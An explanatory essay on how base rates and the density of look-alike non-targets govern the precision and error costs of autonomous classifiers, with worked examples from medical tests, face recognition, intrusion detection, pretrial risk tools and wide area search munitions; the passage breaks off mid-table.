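# How Base Rates and Look-Alikes Determine Where Autonomous Classifiers Can Be Trusted

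## Classifiers, base rates and look-alikes

A classifier is a procedure that sorts cases into targets, which are whatever its owner wants to find, and non-targets. A target might be a tumour on a scan, a fraudulent payment, a post that breaks a platform's rules, or an enemy vehicle. Many classifiers only give advice. Others make autonomous judgments, meaning that their classifications lead to actions, such as freezing a bank account or launching a missile, without a person deciding the individual case. How often such a machine acts wrongly depends partly on how good it is, but also on how rare real targets are where it works and how many of the non-targets there resemble them.

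### One classifier in two settings

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of non-targets. If half of 10,000 cases are targets, 95% of its flags are right. If only 1% are targets, it raises 95 true flags and 495 false ones, so only 16% of its flags are right.

| Outcome among 10,000 cases | Half are targets | 1% are targets |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (targets flagged) | 4,750 | 95 |
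| False negatives (targets missed) | 250 | 5 |
| False positives (non-targets flagged) | 250 | 495 |
| True negatives (non-targets passed over) | 4,750 | 9,405 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 16% |

Every case ends in one of these four outcomes, and the standard measures come from dividing one count by another. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the classifier flags. It is 95% in both settings, 95 of 100 in the rare one and 4,750 of 5,000 in the other. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags, which is 5% in both settings, 495 of 9,900 and 250 of 5,000. Medical papers usually give specificity instead, which is one minus the false positive rate. Precision, which doctors call positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are real targets, 95 of 590 in the rare setting. The base rate, called prevalence in medicine, is the share of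 real targets among everything the classifier examines, 1% in the rare setting and 50% in the other.

Sensitivity is measured only on targets and the false positive rate only on non-targets, so both can stay the same when the mix of cases changes. Precision depends on both groups, so it varies with the mix. With 99 non-targets for every target, a classifier with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate flags about five non-targets for every target it flags. The likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, measures how much a flag should raise the odds that a case is a target. Here it is 19, so a flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 19:99, or about a 16% chance that the case is a target.

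Overall accuracy does not show the difference between the two settings, because the classifier sorts 9,500 of the 10,000 cases correctly in both. In the setting where positive cases are rare, a classifier that never flagged anything would get 9,900 right.

The base rate depends on which cases reach the classifier, so people can change it by selecting those cases. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives the example of a patient with a distinctive rash and a high fever. The disease is far more common among people with those symptoms than among people picked at random, so a positive result from the same test is more likely to be correct. By contrast, police in Cardiff ran face recognition on a crowd of about 170,000 fans at a football final in 2017. The software flagged 2,470 people as possible matches for persons of interest, and 2,297 of those flags were wrong. Just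 7% of the flags were right, even though the software wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the crowd.

Most classifiers score each case and flag those above a threshold. If the classifier in the example scores cases from 0 to 100 and flags everything over 50, raising the threshold to 80 might cut its sensitivity to 80% and its false positive rate to 1%. In the rare setting, that leaves 80 true flags and 99 false ones. Precision rises from 16% to 45%, but the classifier misses 15 more targets. Where half the cases are targets, the same change misses 750 more of them and raises precision only from 95% to about 99%. Swets, Dawes and Monahan describe the usual way to display this tradeoff, which is to plot true positives against false positives for every threshold, giving a bowed curve. The curve bends more sharply for a more accurate classifier, and moving the threshold only selects a different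 point on the same curve.

### Clutter

The 5% in the example is an average over the non-targets that happened to be present. Some non-targets are nothing like a target, and a decent classifier will almost never flag them. Others are look-alikes, which are similar enough to a target that the classifier can mistake them for one. Weapons researchers call them false targets, and machine-learning researchers call them hard negatives. Clutter is the density of look-alikes in an environment, measured per unit of area, per unit of time or per case examined.

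Two places can have the same base rate but very different numbers of look-alikes. For example, each could have 10,000 cases, 1% of them targets, and use the same classifier at the same threshold. In one place, the non-targets look nothing like targets, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, or 99 cases, so about half its flags are right. In the other, many non-targets are look-alikes, and the classifier wrongly flags 20% of the non-targets, or 1,980 cases, so fewer than 5% of its flags are right.

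A smoke alarm's target is smoke from a fire, and its look-alike is smoke from a frying pan. If each hour counts as a case, the base rate is the share of hours in which the house is on fire, which is the same wherever the alarm hangs. Look-alikes are much more common beside the stove, where many meals produce one, than in a bedroom corridor. The National Fire Protection Association's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* describes a 2010 poll in which 73% of Americans whose alarm had sounded in the past year said cooking had set it off, and none said a fire had.

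NIST, the US standards agency, tested ten kinds of cooking and found that in most cases nuisance alarms became less likely as the alarm moved away from the stove. NIST's advice page for householders recommends placing alarms at least 6 feet from the cooking area, and ideally 20. Moving the alarm reduces its exposure to look-alikes without changing the detector, but in the agency's experiments with a kitchen fire, the most distant alarms could leave less than 120 seconds for escape. The alternative is a detector that better distinguishes cooking from fire. In 2015 the US standard for smoke alarms added a test that uses a broiling hamburger to represent cooking in general, and NIST (2024) compared alarms that had passed it with older designs.

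Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect, meaning that a test performs differently in different groups of people. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that few markers are specific to one disease, so conditions very close to the target condition produce false positives. For example, doctors use B-type natriuretic peptide, a substance in the blood, to help diagnose heart failure, but kidney failure and high pressure in the arteries of the lungs can also raise its level.

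Their worked example is a test for bacterial infection in patients with upper respiratory symptoms, 10% of whom have one. One study takes its infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and its comparison group from an orthopaedic clinic. It finds that sensitivity and specificity are both 97%, which implies a precision of 78% at the 10% base rate. Another study tests the general population and finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which implies a precision of 50% at the same base rate. Lower sensitivity explains some of the drop, but most of it comes from the additional false positives. If sensitivity had stayed at 97%, precision would still have fallen to 57%.

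Those figures are hypothetical. Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a real exercise test for coronary artery disease. Its likelihood ratio was 17.0 in patients with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140 and 3.8 in patients with higher pressure, so a positive result multiplied the odds of disease by a factor more than four times as large in the first group.

Teaching examples tend to assume that a test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patient population changes. *Base Rates and Bayes' Theorem*, a set of lecture slides (Vrieze, 2016), moves a test with 87.5% sensitivity and 90% specificity from a clinic where 1% of patients have the disorder to one where 25% do. Under that assumption, precision rises from 8% to 74%. Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted, early theorists of medical diagnosis, made the same assumption, and *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of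 performance* explains why it is false. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* also cites much evidence that specificity varies with the other illnesses present in patients without the target disease.

Look-alikes can also become more common as the base rate rises. Usher-Smith and colleagues report a review of 23 meta-analyses in which pooled specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for every point that prevalence rose. One of their simulations shows how this can happen when a whole population shifts towards disease. More people cross the diagnostic line, and more healthy people also end up just short of it, where a test easily mistakes them for sick. A classifier may therefore be less reliable in a setting with many targets than the base rate alone suggests.

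### Acting, dismissing and referring

The harm from a wrong classification depends on what the system does with the case. It can act on the case, dismiss it, or refer it to a person to decide. One system may do all three, with a different threshold for each.

In the rare setting above, a machine that acts on its 590 flags is wrong 495 times. If the machine may only dismiss cases, it drops the 9,410 it did not flag and leaves the rest to whoever handled them before. Five of the dropped cases are targets, about one in 1,900. Where half the cases are targets, 250 of 5,000 dismissals are wrong, or one in 20. Rarity therefore makes acting on flags less reliable and dismissing cases more reliable. But the machine misses 5% of targets in both settings, and that is the error rate that matters to a patient with a tumour.

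If a machine refers its flags to people, they must find the 95 correct flags among 590. This may be acceptable if each case is quick to check. A smoke alarm works this way, because someone goes to look when it sounds. Most fire alarms are false, as Scientific American points out, but each is a small inconvenience compared with the chance of saving lives. The same error rate would be intolerable if the sensor triggered a device that flooded the kitchen. Referral also depends on people continuing to respond, and false alarms make them less willing to. CPSC, the US consumer safety agency, estimated that people had disabled as many as 20% of the smoke alarms in American homes, and in 2008 its staff began a study of nuisance alarms from cooking.

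### From psychological tests to intrusion alarms

Early work on the base-rate problem came from clinical psychology, where the rare target was often suicide. *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (Rosen, 1954) used the problem to show the limits of predicting any infrequent event. Later writers usually cite *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955), which opens by defining a test as efficient only if it yields more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. Many tests fail this standard. Meehl and Rosen complained that nobody could check most published tests against it because base rates were "virtually never reported". They had also noticed colleagues confusing sensitivity with precision, according to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, a later paper on that confusion.

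Paul Meehl illustrated the argument with numbers in an April 1955 lecture, published as *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (Meehl, 1956). In his first example, a test detects 80% of brain-damaged patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others, in a hospital where 10% of patients have brain damage. Among 1,000 patients, it correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 135, so a positive result is wrong more often than right. Another test detects 85% of psychotic patients and wrongly flags 15% of the others, again at a base rate of 10%. It makes 150 errors per 1,000 patients, while a clinician who called nobody psychotic would make 100. An improved test can still do harm. If a revision raises the detection rate for schizophrenia by 20 percentage points and the false positive rate by only 5, then at the same base rate it adds 20 correct diagnoses and 45 wrong ones per 1,000 patients.

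These calculations treat a missed case and a false flag as equally bad. Meehl acknowledged this in a footnote, adding that anyone who disagrees can put a different ratio into the formula. The assumption matters a great deal for suicide, but Meehl's most striking example largely holds without it. An outpatient clinic had treated about 5,000 patients over eight years, and none had killed themselves. Unless the clinic's suicide indicators were nearly infallible, which Meehl thought absurd, the hours psychologists spent scoring them were of doubtful value.

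The same reversal occurs with a real test, the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Vrieze reproduces 1998 figures for one of its scales. Where 45% of the people tested were targets, one cut-off on the scale classified 82% of everyone tested correctly, while always answering no was right for 55%. Where 16% were targets, the scale was right for 74% of people and always answering no was right for 84%.

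*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the argument to programs that search computer logs for signs of a break-in. A journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000. Axelsson imagined a small site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one innocent record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. Cutting its sensitivity to 70% would lower that only to 58%. But at a false positive rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of alarms would be real, even with perfect detection. The false positive rate therefore affects the result far more than sensitivity does. Records that the detector doesn't flag are almost always innocent,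 which Axelsson called the fallacy in reverse.

These detectors send their alarms to a security officer, and Axelsson doubted that the officer would keep heeding them. No one had run experiments on intrusion alarms, but studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. Axelsson didn't expect faster computers to help, because they would produce more log records without a proportional increase in intrusions.

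The paper admits that its assumed numbers were guesses. It compared them with published tests, in which several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, while the best came close to the requirement. Axelsson was wary of the good results. In the largest evaluation, run for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply when the testers introduced unfamiliar attacks, but false alarms did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected that the testers had varied the attacks but kept the same kind of harmless background traffic, so the detectors were never tested on unfamiliar harmless activity that might resemble an attack. He could not check this because US export restrictions kept the data out of reach.

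## Theory: what accuracy a rare target demands

Axelsson's intrusion detector needed a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 before most of its alarms were real. Bayes' rule gives the corresponding requirement for any classifier at any base rate. The algebra is simplest with odds instead of probabilities.

### The likelihood ratio a flag needs

Suppose a classifier with sensitivity s and false positive rate q examines N cases, of which a share p are targets. It flags spN targets and q(1−p)N non-targets. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a flagged case is a target:

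odds after a flag = p/(1−p) × s/q

The first factor is the odds before the flag, and the second is the likelihood ratio. A precision of a corresponds to odds of a/(1−a), so 50% precision means odds of 1 and 90% means odds of 9. For a precision of at least a, the classifier therefore needs

s/q ≥ a/(1−a) × (1−p)/p

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) derives this bound and applies it to tools that label defendants awaiting trial as high risk for violence. The relationship is standard in epidemiology, as Pollanen acknowledges. It holds for a neural network, a points system or a human judge.

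| Precision wanted | Ratio needed at a 10% base rate | At 5% | At 3% | At 2% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 6.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 | 33 |
| 50% | 9 | 19 | 32.3 | 49 | 99 |
| 75% | 27 | 57 | 97 | 147 | 297 |
| 90% | 81 | 171 | 291 | 441 | 891 |

The classifier in the earlier example has a likelihood ratio of 19, so at least half of its flags are correct only where at least 5% of cases are targets. At a 1% base rate, it would need a ratio of 99 for 50% precision and 891 for 90%.

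Sensitivity cannot exceed 100%, so a large ratio requires a low false positive rate. Perfect sensitivity would raise this classifier's ratio only from 19 to 20, whereas cutting its false positive rate to 1% would raise it to 95. A ratio of 891 requires at most one false flag for every 891 non-targets. When targets are rare, halving the base rate roughly doubles the ratio needed. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026) note in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* that if sensitivity and the false positive rate stay fixed, precision tends to zero as the base rate does.

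### Why rescaling the scores does not help

A developer whose classifier falls short might try recalibrating it, which means adjusting its scores so that, for example, 30% of the cases with a score of 30% turn out to be targets. Pollanen proves that this cannot raise the likelihood ratio. Suppose the developer replaces every score S with f(S), where f is strictly increasing. A case's new score is above f(t) exactly when its old score was above t, so moving the threshold from t to f(t) flags the same cases as before and leaves the ratio unchanged. Some methods also give the same new score to cases that had different scores, which removes some thresholds without creating a better one.

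Recalibration is still useful when a model's estimates are too low. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a test on 894 women, there were 23% more cancers than the model's estimates implied. Surgeons who choose the larger operation whenever the estimate passes 10% would therefore choose it too rarely. Recalibration corrects this by moving them to a more suitable point on the same curve.

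Raising the threshold changes the likelihood ratio, from 19 to 80 in the earlier example, where the stricter threshold has 80% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. But a better tradeoff between sensitivity and false positives requires ranking the cases differently, for example by using new information. Bulgakov and Turchin have applied for a patent on one attempt, in which a second model predicts whether a language model's answer is wrong and, if so, reverses it. They describe this as turning a rare-event problem into a balanced one, but the bound still applies to the final flags.

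### Violence-risk tools

Courts in the United States use risk tools to advise judges on more than a million defendants a year. The same arithmetic would apply if the tools made the detention decisions. In most places, police arrest 2% to 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before trial, so a high-risk label needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to 49 to be right half the time. Pollanen estimates that current tools achieve about 2 to 6.

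The direct evidence for that range comes from one public dataset of scores that a tool called COMPAS gave 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS gave its high-risk label to 39.6% of the people who were later re-arrested for violence and 9.2% of the others, a ratio of 4.3. Under the dataset's broad definition of violence, the base rate was 17.3%, and 47% of the high-risk labels were correct. At a 3% base rate, with the same ratio, only 12% would be correct. For other tools, Pollanen infers low ratios from published measures of how well they rank people, which is weaker evidence. A stricter threshold could raise the ratio, but Pollanen expects that the most widely adopted tool, the Public Safety Assessment, would then flag very few people and miss most of the violence.

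These records also leave out defendants whom judges detained, who may be more dangerous than those released. Pollanen calls this the strongest objection and answers that even doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% would lower the ratio needed only from 32 to about 16. At a 3% base rate, the true ratio would have to be more than seven times the COMPAS estimate for half the labels to be right.

### Adding the costs of error

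Pollanen uses 50% precision as a benchmark because it resembles the legal standard of "more likely than not", but does not recommend it as a rule. In a survey of US federal judges, the average respondent put the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence at about 75%. Reaching 75% precision at a 3% base rate requires a true positive rate 97 times the false positive rate. The precision needed depends on how much harm each error does.

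Let W be the harm done by a wrongful action (one against a non-target) and M the harm done by missing a target. If the odds that a flagged case is a target are 3 to 1, acting on four such cases prevents three misses and causes one wrongful action, so it avoids 3M of harm and causes W. In general, acting is worthwhile only if the odds after a flag exceed W/M.

Suppose that 1% of cases are targets and a wrongful action is 20 times as bad as a miss. The odds that a flagged case is a target must then exceed 20:1, which is a precision of about 95%. Before the flag, the odds are 1:99, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 20 × 99 = 1,980. Even a classifier that caught every target would have to wrongly flag fewer than one non-target in 1,980. A test on 6,000 non-targets that produced no false flags would only just show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was low enough.

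In medicine, a miss is often worse than a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues explain that the usual 10% threshold for ADNEX means accepting nine unnecessary large operations for each woman with cancer who gets the operation she needs. The large operation is therefore justified when the odds of cancer exceed 1:9. In the test, 434 of the 894 women had cancer, so the odds were already well above 1:9, and a surgeon without the model would give everyone the large operation. The model is useful because it identifies women who can have the smaller one. Of the 316 women it put below the threshold, 20 had cancer, or about 1 for every 15 who did not.

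The cost rule applies to each case at its own score, and an average over all the flags can hide bad decisions. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with 100 targets, the classifier flags 95 targets and 495 non-targets at a threshold of 50. At a threshold of 80, it flags 80 targets and 99 non-targets. The cases scoring between the two thresholds are therefore 15 targets and 396 non-targets. Fewer than 4% of these cases are targets, compared with 16% of all the cases flagged at the lower threshold. Someone willing to act at 16% but not at 4% should use the higher threshold.

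### When to refer a case

So far we have assumed that the machine must either act on a case or dismiss it. A third option is to refer the case to a person, which carries its own penalty. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces this idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, and *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for deciding which cases a machine should decline to classify.

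Chow's rule assigns a loss of 1 to every error and c to every referral. If the probability that a case is a target is P, the expected loss is 1−P for acting, P for dismissing, and c for referring. The machine should take the option with the lowest expected loss, so it acts when P is above 1−c, dismisses when P is below c, and refers everything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the machine acts above 80% and dismisses below 20%. There is no need to determine whether P is 88% or 96%, because the machine acts in both cases.

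If a wrongful action causes a loss of W, a miss M and a referral R, the expected loss is (1−P)W from acting, PM from dismissing and R from referring. The machine should act when P exceeds 1−R/W, dismiss when P is below R/M, and refer in between, provided that R is small enough to leave a gap between the two thresholds. Suppose again that a wrongful action is 20 times as bad as a miss, and that a referral is a tenth as bad as a miss. The machine should then act only above 99.5% and dismiss below 10%. At a 1% base rate, acting requires a likelihood ratio of about 19,700, ten times the figure without referral. A machine accurate enough to act when no human is available may therefore need to refer the same case when one is.

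The table applies these costs to the 10,000 cases above, counting a miss as 1. In each row, the machine dismisses every case it does not act on or refer.

| Policy | Wrongful actions | Missed targets | Referrals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on scores over 50 | 495 | 5 | 0 | 9,905 |
| Act on scores over 80 | 99 | 20 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Dismiss everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Refer scores over 50 | 0 | 5 | 590 | 64 |
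| Refer scores over 80 | 0 | 20 | 179 | 38 |

Acting on the flags is far worse than having no classifier, but the same classifier is valuable for choosing which cases people should see. The last two rows assume that people decide every referred case correctly. If they wrongly approve action against 1% of the non-targets they see, referring all 590 flags gives a loss of about 163, which is worse than dismissing everything. At the same error rate, referring only the 179 higher-scoring flags gives a loss of about 58.

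Chow's rule also requires the true probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that these cannot be known in practice, and that errors in estimating them strongly affect the result. It instead limits the share of targets, and separately the share of non-targets, that the machine may decline to classify, which requires neither probabilities nor costs. A machine can also give a confident score to a case unlike anything in its training data. *Classification with Reject Option* therefore distinguishes ambiguous cases, which could plausibly belong to either class, from novel ones. A rule based only on the score will refer the ambiguous cases but may act on a novel look-alike.

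### Why dismissing looks safer than acting

The classifier that flags 590 of the 10,000 cases dismisses the other 9,410, and 99.95% of those dismissals are correct. This figure is far higher than its 16% precision mainly because 99% of the cases are harmless. If a coin toss decided which cases to dismiss, 99% of the dismissals would also be correct, but half the targets would be missed.

A dismissal multiplies the odds that a case is a target by the share of targets the classifier dismisses divided by the share of non-targets it dismisses. Here that is 5% over 95%, or 1/19, which takes the odds from 1:99 to 1:1,881. A flag is equally strong evidence in the other direction and multiplies the odds by 19, but this raises them only to 19:99. Dismissals are more reliable than flags here entirely because the odds were low to begin with.

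Since the classifier still misses 5% of targets, its owner has to weigh the harm of a miss against the burden of a referral. Without a classifier, dismissing a case unseen is better than referring it only if a miss is less than 100 times as bad as a referral. Once this classifier has labelled the case negative, that limit rises to about 1,900 times. This may be ample for a spam filter, but missing a tumour could easily be more than 1,900 times as bad as taking a second look at a scan.

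### Why the area under the ROC curve hides rarity

Developers often summarise a classifier by the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because each comparison pairs one target with one non-target, the area doesn't depend on how many non-targets there are.

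*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which the area under the ROC curve is 0.934 whether targets make up 50% or 5% of cases. Precision, however, is 94.4% at the higher base rate and 47.2% at the lower one. Both figures follow from combining the base rate with a likelihood ratio of about 17.

In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) tested systems from 11 teams competing to detect early cancer in images of the gullet. The patients had Barrett's oesophagus, which raises the risk of cancer. The best system had an area under the ROC curve of 0.920. With the threshold set to catch 90% of cancers, 32% of its flags were right on the full test set, where about 12% of images showed cancer or its precursors. When the organisers resampled the images to give one target for every 100 non-targets, its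 precision fell to 3.5%, and no team reached 4%. The full-set figures imply a likelihood ratio of only about 3.4, with false flags on roughly a quarter of the harmless images.

A classifier can have an area of 0.920 and still have such a low ratio because the area averages over every threshold, including many that nobody looking for a rare target would use. At a 1% base rate, 50% precision requires a false positive rate of about 1% or less. Only the leftmost hundredth of the plot meets that condition, and it contributes at most 0.01 to the area.

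Many researchers therefore prefer the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against sensitivity (called recall in machine learning). The area under it, also known as average precision, falls from 0.918 to 0.463 between the two settings in *Model validation in machine learning*. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argued for the curve using simulated classifiers, some of which did well among the highest scores and some poorly. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the ROC area because even a small false positive rate can produce many false flags. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), about a rare heart condition, uses average precision as its main measure for similar reasons, but notes that a perfect ranking scores 1 at any base rate.

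Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) reply in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* that this criticism mistakes a strength for a flaw. In their simulations, the same point on one classifier's ROC curve gave a precision of 0.87 with nine non-targets per target and 0.39 with 99. The area under the ROC curve stayed the same, but the area under the precision-recall curve changed too much to allow fair comparisons between datasets with different base rates, even after subtracting or dividing by the base rate. For people who care mainly about the highest-scoring cases, they recommend measuring only the left-hand part of the ROC curve.

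McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers claiming that the precision-recall area is better when targets are rare, 167 of them without a citation. They prove that the difference between this measure and the ROC area is how they weight mistakes. Correcting any wrongly ordered pair of neighbouring cases raises the ROC area by the same amount, but raises the precision-recall area more when the pair has high scores. They recommend the precision-recall area where false positives are much worse than misses, and the ROC area for cancer screening, where the worst mistake is giving a target a low score. They also warn that the precision-recall area can favour improvements for groups with higher base rates. Their simulations showed this clearly, but results on real datasets were mixed where the groups' base rates were close.

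By that argument, a machine that acts on rare targets and can do great harm to non-targets is a good candidate for evaluation by the precision-recall area, because of that harm and not because its targets are rare. The choice of measure matters mostly for comparing classifiers during development, though. Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" and Pollanen has a section headed "Why AUC Misleads", but they agree that no value of the ROC area shows that a tool is fit for use.

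Jaspers and colleagues would instead report precision at a sensitivity that doctors require, such as 90%. Van Calster and colleagues object that a fixed sensitivity can imply very different tradeoffs in different settings. They prefer net benefit, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives weighted by their relative harm. With a weight of 20, acting on all 590 flags in the example has a net benefit of 95 − 9,900 = −9,805, compared with zero for doing nothing. Net benefit is the better guide to a decision when people can agree on the weight. When they can't, each person can use the sensitivity and false positive rate at the threshold in use to work out the consequences for their own weight and base rate.

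### What has to stay fixed

The likelihood-ratio bound is exact if the ratio describes the setting where the classifier will be used. Applying a ratio measured in one setting to another also requires assuming that sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same when the base rate changes. Pollanen's projection of the COMPAS result to a 3% base rate relies on this assumption. Richardson and colleagues built it into their simulations by drawing scores from the same distributions each time, and Jaspers and colleagues kept it roughly true by reusing the same images.

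The spectrum effect violates this assumption in medicine, and look-alikes can violate it in any field. If the classifier in the example wrongly flags 10% of non-targets in use instead of 5%, its likelihood ratio halves to 9.5, and its precision at a 1% base rate falls from 16% to about 9%.

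## Theory: how look-alikes set the number of wrong actions

The number of wrong actions a machine takes in a new place depends on how many look-alikes it meets there. Engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked out this relationship for wide area search munitions, small flying weapons that compare the objects they pass with stored models of targets and dive into the first one they classify as a target. No person approves the attack, which destroys the munition.

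### The false attack rate

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, starts from the density of look-alikes. If there are D of them per square kilometre, and the munition attacks each one it meets with probability g, then

false attack rate r = D × g

This is the number of false attacks per square kilometre that the munition would make if it could keep searching after each one. We can find the chance of searching an area A without a false attack by dividing the area into n small patches. If look-alikes lie at random and independently of one another, each patch has a chance of about rA/n of producing a false attack. The chance that no patch produces one is (1 − rA/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rA) as the patches shrink.

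Suppose a sensor attacks 1% of the look-alikes it meets and searches 50 km².

| Look-alikes per km² | Average false attacks if the search never stopped (rA) | Chance of at least one false attack | Chance of reaching a single target first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 39% | 79% |
| 100 | 50 | nearly 100% | 2% |

The last column gives the chance that the munition reaches a single target, equally likely to be anywhere in the area, without first attacking a look-alike. Jacques calculates this by averaging e^(−ra) over every possible target position a, which gives (1 − e^(−rA))/(rA). In his own example, also covering 50 km², mission success starts to fall steeply once the false attack rate passes 0.01 per km², the rate in the middle row.

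Holding the chance of a false attack to 1% in the densest setting would require an error rate of about 2 in a million, 5,000 times lower than that of the sensor in the example. To show this rate with 95% confidence, testers would have to present the sensor with about 1.5 million look-alikes and see no errors.

The risk of a false attack increases with the number of flights, just as it does with the density of look-alikes. A single flight over the emptiest area has a 0.5% risk, but 100 such flights over different ground cover 5,000 km² and have a 39% chance of at least one false attack.

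The assumption that look-alikes are located independently of each other is often wrong, since vehicles park together and follow roads. Suppose half of all search areas contain no look-alikes and the other half contain two per km². The average density is still one per km², and the average number of false attacks in an unlimited search doesn't change. But the chance of at least one false attack falls from 39% to 32%, because the errors are concentrated in the crowded areas. An average over a region can therefore badly understate the risk of a route that follows a highway.

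### What belongs to the sensor and what belongs to the place

Jacques treats g as a measure of the sensor and its software, while D depends on the target and where the munition searches for it. For example, he says a search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert would have a much lower false attack rate than a search for a command van around a highway intersection, where ordinary traffic includes many similar vehicles. Testers can estimate g by flying the sensor over objects without releasing the weapon, but they have to set D separately for each kind of terrain, so a false attack rate measured on a test range may not hold elsewhere.

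This division works only if g stays the same from place to place, and it won't if the places contain different kinds of look-alike. Jacques therefore adds up the kinds:

r = D₁g₁ + D₂g₂ + D₃g₃ + …

In one of Jacques's examples, the sensor mistakes 5% of one kind of object for targets, 10% of another and 20% of a third. If these make up 60%, 10% and 30% of the look-alikes, the overall error rate is 10%. In a place where the proportions were 30%, 10% and 60%, it would be 14.5%. The false attack rate would rise by almost half, with the same sensor and the same number of look-alikes. Error rates also depend on the angle of view, so Jacques suggests recording them separately for objects seen from different sides.

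Testers also have some freedom in deciding what counts as a look-alike. If one tester counts every vehicle and another counts only trucks, the first will report a higher D and a lower g. Their false attack rates can still agree, but combining one tester's D with the other's g would give a meaningless result.

Separating the kinds of look-alike also lets a planner estimate how many false attacks would hit civilian vehicles. In *Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles*, Kish (2005) gives the possibility of an autonomous weapon destroying a school bus full of children as a reason for the research. The dissertation also counts decoys and objects of little strategic value as look-alikes. In a single total, a decoy and a bus count equally. Multiplying each term in the sum by the harm of attacking that kind of object would give the expected harm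 per square kilometre, which is closer to what a decision-maker needs.

### Precision and total harm

A munition's precision depends on targets as well as look-alikes. If there are T targets per square kilometre and the sensor recognises a share s of them, then

precision = sT/(sT + gD)

*Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Dunkel, 2002) uses this formula to estimate whether a reported target is real. It is the earlier base-rate calculation with densities in place of shares, so T and D affect the estimate only through their ratio. The false attack rate does not depend on T.

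A sensor that recognises 80% of targets and falsely reports 1% of look-alikes has a precision of 44% where there is one target per 100 km² and one look-alike per km². Its precision is the same where both are 100 times as common, but the average number of false reports over 50 km² rises from 0.5 to 50. A munition that can attack only once cannot act on all 50, but a large fleet could, and software that freezes bank accounts could also act on that many false reports.

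Precision can also rise without reducing the danger to bystanders. If targets in the sparse place became ten times as common, precision would rise from 44% to 89%, but the sensor would still report a look-alike as a target once every two searches on average. The extra targets might justify the search despite that danger.

If there are no targets, precision is zero and the false reports continue. Even with a false positive rate of one in 100,000, Axelsson's intrusion detector would raise about ten false alarms on a day without a break-in. Likewise, *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) points out that when police use face recognition to search a database for someone who is not in it, any match must be false.

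### Putting a cap on false attacks

A stricter threshold lowers both s and g. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, look for the threshold that gives the best chance of attacking a target while keeping the chance of a false attack below a cap. (They write α for the density of look-alikes, whereas Jacques had used α for the false attack rate. Here D and r keep their meanings.)

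Their hypothetical sensor follows the curve g = s/(100 − 99s), where s is the fraction of targets recognised and g is the fraction of look-alikes attacked. A munition with this sensor attacks 2.5% of look-alikes when it recognises 72% of targets, and 1.3% when it recognises 56%. They apply the curve to three settings, each with one munition and a fixed threshold.

| Average contents of the search area | Correct attack, no cap | False attack, no cap | Cap on false attacks | Correct attack, with cap |
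|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 target anywhere, 25 look-alikes | 53.5% | 31.8% | 20% | 48.3% |
| 5 targets anywhere, 50 look-alikes | 79.3% | 16.1% | 10% | 71.1% |
| 1 target near the centre of a large circle, about 390 look-alikes | 61.5% | 38.5% | 20% | 5.7% |

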